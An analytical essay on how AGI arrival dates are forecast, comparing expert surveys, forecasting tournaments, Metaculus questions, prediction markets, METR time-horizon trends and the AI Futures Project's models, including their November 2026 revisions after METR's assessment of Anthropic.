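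Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 did not take part, and the respondents may differ from the rest. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey was biased toward alarm. AI Impacts replies that response rates near 10% are normal for surveys that invite so many people, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. It also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole group.

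That is a good answer to the charge of alarmism, but it concerns the extinction question, and people who agree about the danger may still disagree about the date. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the effects of such machines. If the same share of those who answered the HLMI question had this interest, and all of them were certain of HLMI by 2047, excluding them would lower the combined probability for that year from 50% to about 44%. Respondents with this interest therefore can't account for most of the forecast.

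The other known differences are modest. Women were about a third less likely to respond than average, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond. They tend to expect HLMI sooner, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

### Whether building AI helps in forecasting it

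Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Knowing how to train a model helps a researcher judge which technical problems remain, but it helps less in predicting how much money investors will provide or whether governments will intervene, and it provides no practice in stating probabilities. People with strong forecasting records can also expect different dates than AI experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected one software milestone two years sooner.

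In its FAQ, AI Impacts lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions as the first of the survey's serious limitations, and adds that the answers vary so widely that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average. The combined forecast could still be good if their errors cancel out, but some won't, because the fixed-year form pushes everyone who gets it toward later dates. Inviting another 20,000 people would measure that bias more precisely without removing it.

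Grace defends the survey mainly by arguing that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate AI is already guessing how soon AI will become powerful, and the guesses of a large number of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates that call for more careful study. Rough estimates are enough to show that an early arrival isn't a fringe idea among researchers, but not to justify planning around 2042 instead of 2047.

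The survey's narrower predictions will test the respondents' forecasting skill more fairly. In 2023 they gave each of two things at least a 50% chance of happening by 2028: that AI would be able to build an entire payment-processing website from scratch, and that it would be able to fine-tune a language model without help. Both predictions have clearer criteria than HLMI, and readers will be able to check them within about two years.

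## Forecasting tournaments and question platforms

In a forecasting tournament, each participant answers many questions, can revise those answers at any time, and gets a score for each question once the outcome is clear. This builds a record of each participant's accuracy, though mostly on events much nearer than AGI. A single survey can't produce such a record, and researchers who answer one rarely learn how well they did.

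### How accurate forecasters revise

The best evidence on revising forecasts comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a president would leave office by a certain date. After each season it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead. Most AGI forecasts cover much longer periods than 300 days.

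Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used the tournament to study how good forecasters change their minds. They analyzed 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 questions, half of which stayed open for 81 days or less. On average, participants gave one forecast and one revision per question, and a revision moved the probability by 20 percentage points. To keep luck out of the comparison, the researchers measured people's habits on a random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half.

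People who made small, frequent revisions were the most accurate. These are the average Brier scores, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5:

| | Infrequent revisions | Frequent revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Large revisions | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Small revisions | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Superforecasters, once they had earned the title and worked in teams, made about five forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time.

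Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that forecasters should move in small steps. When they recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. Revisions 20–30% larger would have improved them by about 0.3%. Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because they had started with better forecasts and had less to correct. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but finished well ahead. They also read more of the news that the site linked to, so checking often probably helped them.

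It is less clear whether this carries over to AGI. Atanasov and colleagues say their results may not hold for clinical drug trials, because the public data arrive in a few very informative steps. They were less worried about sudden political events, since their questions had covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. Evidence about AI arrives both steadily and in large steps. Benchmark scores and revenue figures come out all the time, while METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress on a single day in November 2026, and Eli Lifland then moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher by about three years.

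That looks like the habit of a poor forecaster by the tournament's standards, but the right size for a revision depends on the evidence. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance and then reads a report that was four times as likely to appear if the milestone is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the probability should rise to 50%. A forecaster who moved only 11 points, to imitate superforecasters, would be ignoring most of the evidence in the report. A jump may still show that the forecaster should have moved sooner, which was Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about the November update.

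### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament's four stages, which took place over four months. FRI rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

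By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
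| The score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance, but the experts were less wrong. The four results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are far from independent because all four depended largely on how fast language models improved.

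The experts' lead also disappeared outside AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found no difference across all 38 questions between superforecasters and experts in their own fields. On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, twice the superforecasters' figure, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Experts may expect faster progress in their own fields than outsiders do, which would make their forecasts more accurate than outsiders' when a field speeds up and less accurate when it stalls.

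Individually, members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule suits such questions, but it could never predict the arrival of AGI.

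Participants who did well on the tournament's 38 early questions held much the same range of views about the risks of this century as those who did badly. Accuracy on those questions therefore didn't show whose long-term views to trust, although the organizers had hoped it would.

One open question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge avoids disputes over who decides, but it makes the forecast partly about his standards. If Bostrom doesn't affirm it, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, since both groups expected that. If he does, it will favor the experts by 9 to 1.

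### The LEAP panel and its median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in 2025 with *Introducing LEAP* and plans to run for three years. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with about 60 superforecasters and a large group from the public.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to FRI's summary gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.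 This definition sets a higher standard for each task but doesn't require success in every occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

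Reports of "AGI by 2050" usually drop the condition. Including it makes the chance of AGI by 2050 half of 80%, or 40%. The unconditional median is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts that date around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that including the condition moves the median several years later.

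The answer also depends on when the panelists agree that AGI has arrived, which may be some time after it does. A forecaster who expects a system to meet the definition in 2040 and the panel to argue about it for five years should answer 2045.

FRI had earlier run into a related problem with a question on how fast AI would progress by 2030. It had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later vote among several scenarios, then reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. A panelist who predicts that 30% will choose the fast scenario may think there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for it, or may be sure that the evidence will be mixed and that 30% will read it as fast. FRI revised its wording after readers pointed this out. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* includes the further objection that even the slowest scenario contained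 advances, such as capable household robots, that other forecasters didn't expect by 2030.

### Short-range forecasts that events overtook

In the same spring survey, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AI had therefore made most of the predicted gain more than seven months before the end of the year.

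The panel's forecasts had been less accurate the previous winter for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

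A reader's comment makes this look less dramatic than five years of progress in a few weeks. The set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the best four models had each solved one, for a combined total of three different problems, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no AI had solved before. The forecast was still much too low, but with so few problems, each one is worth almost seven percentage points.

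Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress at times. In 2025, many expected scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified to approach 90%, but scores ended the year near 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In an open survey for that year, participants' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who volunteer for such surveys probably follow AI closely, which may be why they did better than LEAP's experts.

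In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. He suggests that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the conclusion favors his earlier view, although he says his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low. The 18-month comparison doesn't show that the same correction would work for a company head's forecast of AGI.

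### Why a panel can be wrong about benchmarks and right about AGI

Suppose a panel expects AI to reach some coding milestone at the start of 2030 and AGI 20 years later, in 2050. The milestone arrives at the start of 2028 instead. Counting from the start of 2026, AI has taken two years to do what the panel thought would take four.

If the panel misjudged only the coding, the remaining 20 years of its forecast are unchanged and AGI arrives in 2048. If it misjudged the speed of everything by the same factor, the full 24 years shrink to 12 and AGI arrives in 2038. The same error on the benchmark therefore justifies moving the AGI date two years earlier or 12 years earlier, depending on what the panelists thought would happen in the 20 years after the milestone.

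There are decent reasons to think those years involve different problems. As Epoch AI notes, many companies work specifically on raising their scores on well-known benchmarks, so a score can rise faster than general ability. LEAP's definition also requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so the hardest one determines the date. If AI had an independent 98% chance of meeting the standard in each of 50 occupations by a certain year, it would have only a 36% chance of meeting it in all 50. In reality, success in one occupation makes success in others more likely, but the requirement still pushes the date later.

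The panel's AGI forecast could also be right by luck. Its members may have underestimated both how fast scores would rise and how much work remains after AI gets a high score, and these errors would partly cancel. Even so, if scores repeatedly rise faster than the panel predicted, an AGI forecast should move somewhat earlier, because such surprises are more likely if all of AI is moving faster than the panel assumed.

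FRI has seen some movement of this kind. It twice asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely effect by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the rise.

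After the AGI question, FRI asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions in May and June for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 16 June and 7 July, it asked about possible benefits for *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026). The median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and gave a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Growth of 5% would be more than twice the recent rate, but far from the upheaval that the AI Futures Project expects within a few years of automated AI research. The panel's late AGI date may therefore reflect a general belief that AI changes the world gradually. Its members' errors on coding tests don't directly contradict that belief.

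The 2050 median also predates METR's report on Anthropic by about six months, so quoting it in December 2026 as the experts' response to that report would be a mistake.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. Journalists often cite two of its questions, one on the first "weakly general" AI and one on the first "general" AI. In both, a single system has to pass all four tests:

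| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every MMLU subject, and 90% on average |
| Problem solving | A mathematics score in the top quarter on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages | 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
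| Action | Exploring all the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions, with suitable robot hardware |

Neither question measures whether AI can do most jobs. A system could pass all four general AI tests and still be a poor lawyer, and a system that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't assemble a model car. Metaculus's date for "AGI" therefore can't be compared directly with LEAP's, which covers every non-physical occupation but no robots.

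According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median for general AI in December 2024 was 2031. In late February 2026 it was April 2033, and by mid-March it was September 2032. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for general AI, from about 1,900 forecasters, and 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800. The July figures predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September and METR's November report, so they aren't a guide to what forecasters think now.

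### Why the median moved later as AI improved

Between December 2024 and July 2026, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and became able to complete much longer software tasks. Over the same period, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI shifted to a date more than a year later.

The passage of time could explain much of that change. At the end of 2024, the median was about six and a half years away, taking 2031 to mean mid-2031. In July 2026, it was a little over six years away. If a forecaster had given general AI a constant chance of about 10% a year, their median would have moved in almost the same way without their learning anything new about AI.

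The strictness of the tests may explain some of the rest. If forecasters think the model car will be the last test AI passes, progress in mathematics and coding does little to bring the date forward. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites another Metaculus forecast, which puts a general household robot in mid-2032. That is close to the July date for general AI, as we would expect if robotics were the main obstacle, though the match could be a coincidence.

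The question also can't resolve positively until somebody runs the tests. No AI company earns much by showing that its latest model can explore an old video game within 100 hours, so a system that could pass may exist for months or years before anyone demonstrates it under the right conditions. A careful forecaster will add that delay to the date. Participants who answer the question as written will give later dates than those who read only its title, and the median will shift later if the first group grows.

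The median can also move because different people take part. Suppose 60 forecasters say 2030 and 40 say 2040, so the median is 2030. Twenty of the first group then stop updating and drop out of the calculation, while ten newcomers say 2040. That leaves 40 forecasts for 2030 and 50 for 2040, so the median moves to 2040 although nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes its published figure more responsive but also gives active forecasters more influence.

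AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current events, and others came second and fifth. Developers can test an AI system on old questions by giving it only data from before the outcome, then change its instructions and try again, which no human forecaster can do. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that the open problem is how far this success extends to less ordinary questions. When FRI tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. AGI dates are harder still because developers have no past arrivals of AGI to test their systems on.

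Metaculus has also hosted AGI questions that are easier to settle. One of them, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, resolved as "No". A public claim is simple to check, but it is a worse guide to when AGI will arrive, because a company could make one without having AGI, or have AGI and say nothing for legal or commercial reasons.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract for AGI by the end of 2030 costs 15 cents, reporters will usually describe that as a 15% chance. For an event several years away, the traders' own estimates could be quite different.

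In December 2026, a trader who could earn 4% a year in a savings account would value a dollar paid in four years at about 85 cents. If the trader believes the chance is 5%, the "yes" contract is worth about 4 cents to them, and the "no" contract, with its 95% chance of paying out, is worth about 81 cents. When "yes" costs 15 cents, "no" costs about 85, so the trader has no reason to buy it despite thinking the market's probability is three times too high. The trader has no reason to buy either contract at any "yes" price between about 4 and 19 cents, and a fee of one cent per contract widens this range to roughly 3 to 20 cents. An exchange can remove most of this problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up, but that doesn't remove the part caused by fees.

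Skilled traders also have better uses for their money. Hindustan Times mentions a developer of AI forecasters who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large prediction market. Nobody can earn that kind of return by waiting four years for one contract to pay out, so the traders most able to correct a mispriced AGI contract may not bother to.

Vague rules distort the price further, because traders have to predict the ruling as well as the event. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive before the deadline. The trader also expects a 50% chance that the exchange will recognize AGI if it arrives, and a 5% chance that it will wrongly pay out after some company's announcement if AGI doesn't arrive. The chance of a payout is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%, or 18.5%. A reader who takes a price of 18.5% as the probability of AGI will underestimate the trader's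 figure by more than a third. Astral Codex Ten says that resolution criteria constantly trip up users of prediction markets and Metaculus, and this is more likely to happen with a question about AGI than with one about an election.

Even a market with perfect rules would have trouble forecasting AGI, because a dollar may not be worth the same after AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has little use for winnings that come only if it arrives. Such a trader may refuse to buy "yes" at 15 cents even if they think the chance is 50%.

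## Measured trends and the models built on them

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project made the forecast that alarmed people in November 2026 by extrapolating from measurements of how fast AI is improving, rather than by using a survey or tournament. Many forecasters use this method, and most of them have relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

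### From a time horizon to a date

METR collects software tasks and records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the AI systems of that time almost always completed tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about 4 hours. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success at every task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Both horizons describe how hard tasks are in terms of the time people need, and an AI may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

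Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Forecasters who give more weight to recent systems use a doubling time closer to four months. Dividing the target length by the present horizon gives the factor by which the horizon must grow. The number of doublings needed to grow by that factor, multiplied by the doubling time, gives the time remaining until the forecast date.

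Take Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for which METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. METR's Megan Kinniment counts a month of work as 167 hours, according to 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, a Taiwanese news report. Reaching that length takes 5.75 doublings, and reaching a year of work, about 2,000 hours, takes 9.3. Counting from May 2026 gives these dates:

| Target, at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
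|---|---|---|
| One month of work | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year of work | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The earliest and latest dates are three and a half years apart, although all four start from the same measurement. An error in that measurement would change the dates less. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. If errors in those estimates made the present horizon look twice as long as it is, each date would be one doubling time later, which is four or seven months.

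The choice of target is harder to settle, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that readers had taken METR's trend as confirmation of AGI within five years, when the trend provided little information about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since sped up, which weakens the evidence against those forecasts but doesn't make the trend more informative about AGI. An AI that completes year-long programming tasks might still be unable to run a hospital department, or to do a programmer's job at a company where many of the requirements aren't written down.

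### Doublings that get shorter

A constant doubling time may also be the wrong assumption. Someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, so later doublings might be easier than earlier ones. *AI 2027* gave this possibility a good deal of weight in its 2025 timelines model, using a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

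If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. In the example above, AI would reach tasks that take a year of work in June 2028 instead of June 2029, and tasks of any length by September 2029.

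In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, with this curve as one of its main targets. Titotal argued that the model's authors had given too little justification for such a curve, that it fitted the past data badly, and that a graph they had publicized did not match the model's output. The 40 months don't depend on how capable AI is today. If the horizon in May 2026 had been 3 seconds instead of 3.1 hours, barely enough for AI to finish a line of code, it would still reach a year of work in 36 months on the same curve, only 11 months later than when starting from 3.1 hours.

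Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted several of the specific criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the idea that doublings should get shorter, for the reason given above. Titotal thought it unwise to base serious decisions on a shaky model. Lifland answered that people who ignore the model will still act on some guess about timing, usually one they have examined less.

I find it hard to fault either of them on that last point, but the technical dispute has mostly gone in titotal's favor. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. The first is that it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that people disagree so strongly about how fast the doubling times shrink that their predictions can differ vastly.

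### The AI Futures Model

The group's present model, first published at the end of 2025, uses the trend only as one input. It works roughly like this:

1. It estimates effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling either one doubles effective compute.
2. It sets a level of effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder.
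3. As AI approaches that level, it speeds up coding. It also gains research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.
4. Both gains make software improve faster, which raises effective compute and so makes the AI better still. A shortage of computing power for experiments limits the effect.
5. The group runs the model many times with different inputs, which gives a spread of dates, and each forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever they think it leaves out.

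Until August 2026, time horizons determined the level in the second step. The group then added two alternatives, one using AI companies' revenue and one using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It prefers uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI is no help, so the group assumes the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. In a simplified version of the model, the excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028.

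The weak point is the present uplift. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two figures but changing that one gives:

| Present coding uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgment somewhere between the two results.

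Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But the forecasters who used the model in August still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. For the same probabilities, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland gave January 2030 and October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

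### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Three months later, on 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a measurement that was very unlikely under the August model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had examined Anthropic's research from the inside from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark results for unreleased systems, along with data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

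The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. People have quoted several figures from the assessment as if they meant the same thing, so it helps to separate them:

| Rate compared with earlier | What the figure describes |
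|---|---|
| about 2 times | METR's overall judgment of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks |
| 1.9 times | growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | results under other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 times | the result when other developers' systems are included |
| 1.3 or 3 times | values that would not surprise METR |

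The last row is METR's own statement of how far off its judgment might be, as both Lifland and colleagues and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) report it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz abbreviates it to a confidence interval, which makes it sound calculated, but it is a looser claim. At the low end of the range, 1.3 times the old rate, Anthropic would take about 18 months to make two years' worth of its earlier progress. At the high end, 3 times the old rate, it would take 8 months.

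According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its systems' abilities, which would make some of the later growth illusory. Or Anthropic may tune its systems to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that mixing in the rivals' scores distorts the measured trend. The first explanation implies an acceleration well below two, while the second is compatible with one near two.

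The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, with other factors mattering more in late 2025. Users of Anthropic's best internal system reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for an earlier system a few months before. Those figures came from informal polls and interviews, and if they were roughly right for research as a whole, it would be odd for progress to have only doubled. This may be largely because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

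Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

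There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its AI, and Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR was also willing to criticize Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July systems posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company gets some benefit from appearing to improve quickly.

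### How one estimate moved the forecast

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's share is 0.72, and 1 plus 0.72 is about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

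The result is surprising only if the calculation uses METR's figure for Anthropic's systems alone. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives about 1.3, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected for the year.

The group stresses that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If, for example, progress rose only with the square root of researchers' output, because they share a fixed supply of computers, they would need 2.9 times the output to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

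To forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the group tried several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
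| Keeping only the model runs that match a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because these methods draw on much the same evidence about one company over about a year. An error in that evidence would affect most of the rows.

The last method kept only runs in which the speed-up from AI had reached 1.7 by November, which were fewer than 400 out of every 10,000 runs of the most aggressive August model. Discarding the rest treats the 1.7 estimate as correct, but METR itself would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, so a run with a speed-up of 1.4 is still plausible. Giving such runs some weight would restore many slower futures. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, that one extra data point moved the dates later.

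The group's final forecasts are more cautious than this method's. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, the group considers SAR likely in 2027 and gives a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. It also investigated why the August model had been wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion.

### Twenty-one months of revisions

This table sets out the group's main revisions, with each milestone kept separate. A date is the forecaster's median unless the entry gives a probability:

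| When | Milestone | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | TED-AI | Kokotajlo: 2027 to 2028 | a judgment made before the group published a model |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | TED-AI | Kokotajlo: 2028 to December 2030; Lifland: 2031 to January 2035 | a new model in which AI speeds up research less before coding is automated |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028 | faster growth in METR's time horizons |
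| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 to November 2027 | new methods using uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 to 2027; Lifland: about 2030 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | all authors: 35–65% before 2028 | the same |

The long delay in the second row came mostly from corrections to the model. The group had changed its view of how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding, and these better assumptions moved the date even though nothing dramatic had happened in the world. April's revision was a fairly ordinary response to data. August's revision combined new methods with new figures.

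The group delayed its forecast because it assumed that early speed-ups would be smaller. Less than a year later, METR's assessment contradicted that assumption with evidence that they were larger. The January revision may still have been reasonable given what was known then, but the contradiction suggests that readers shouldn't treat the latest revision as final, especially while the group can't explain what went wrong.

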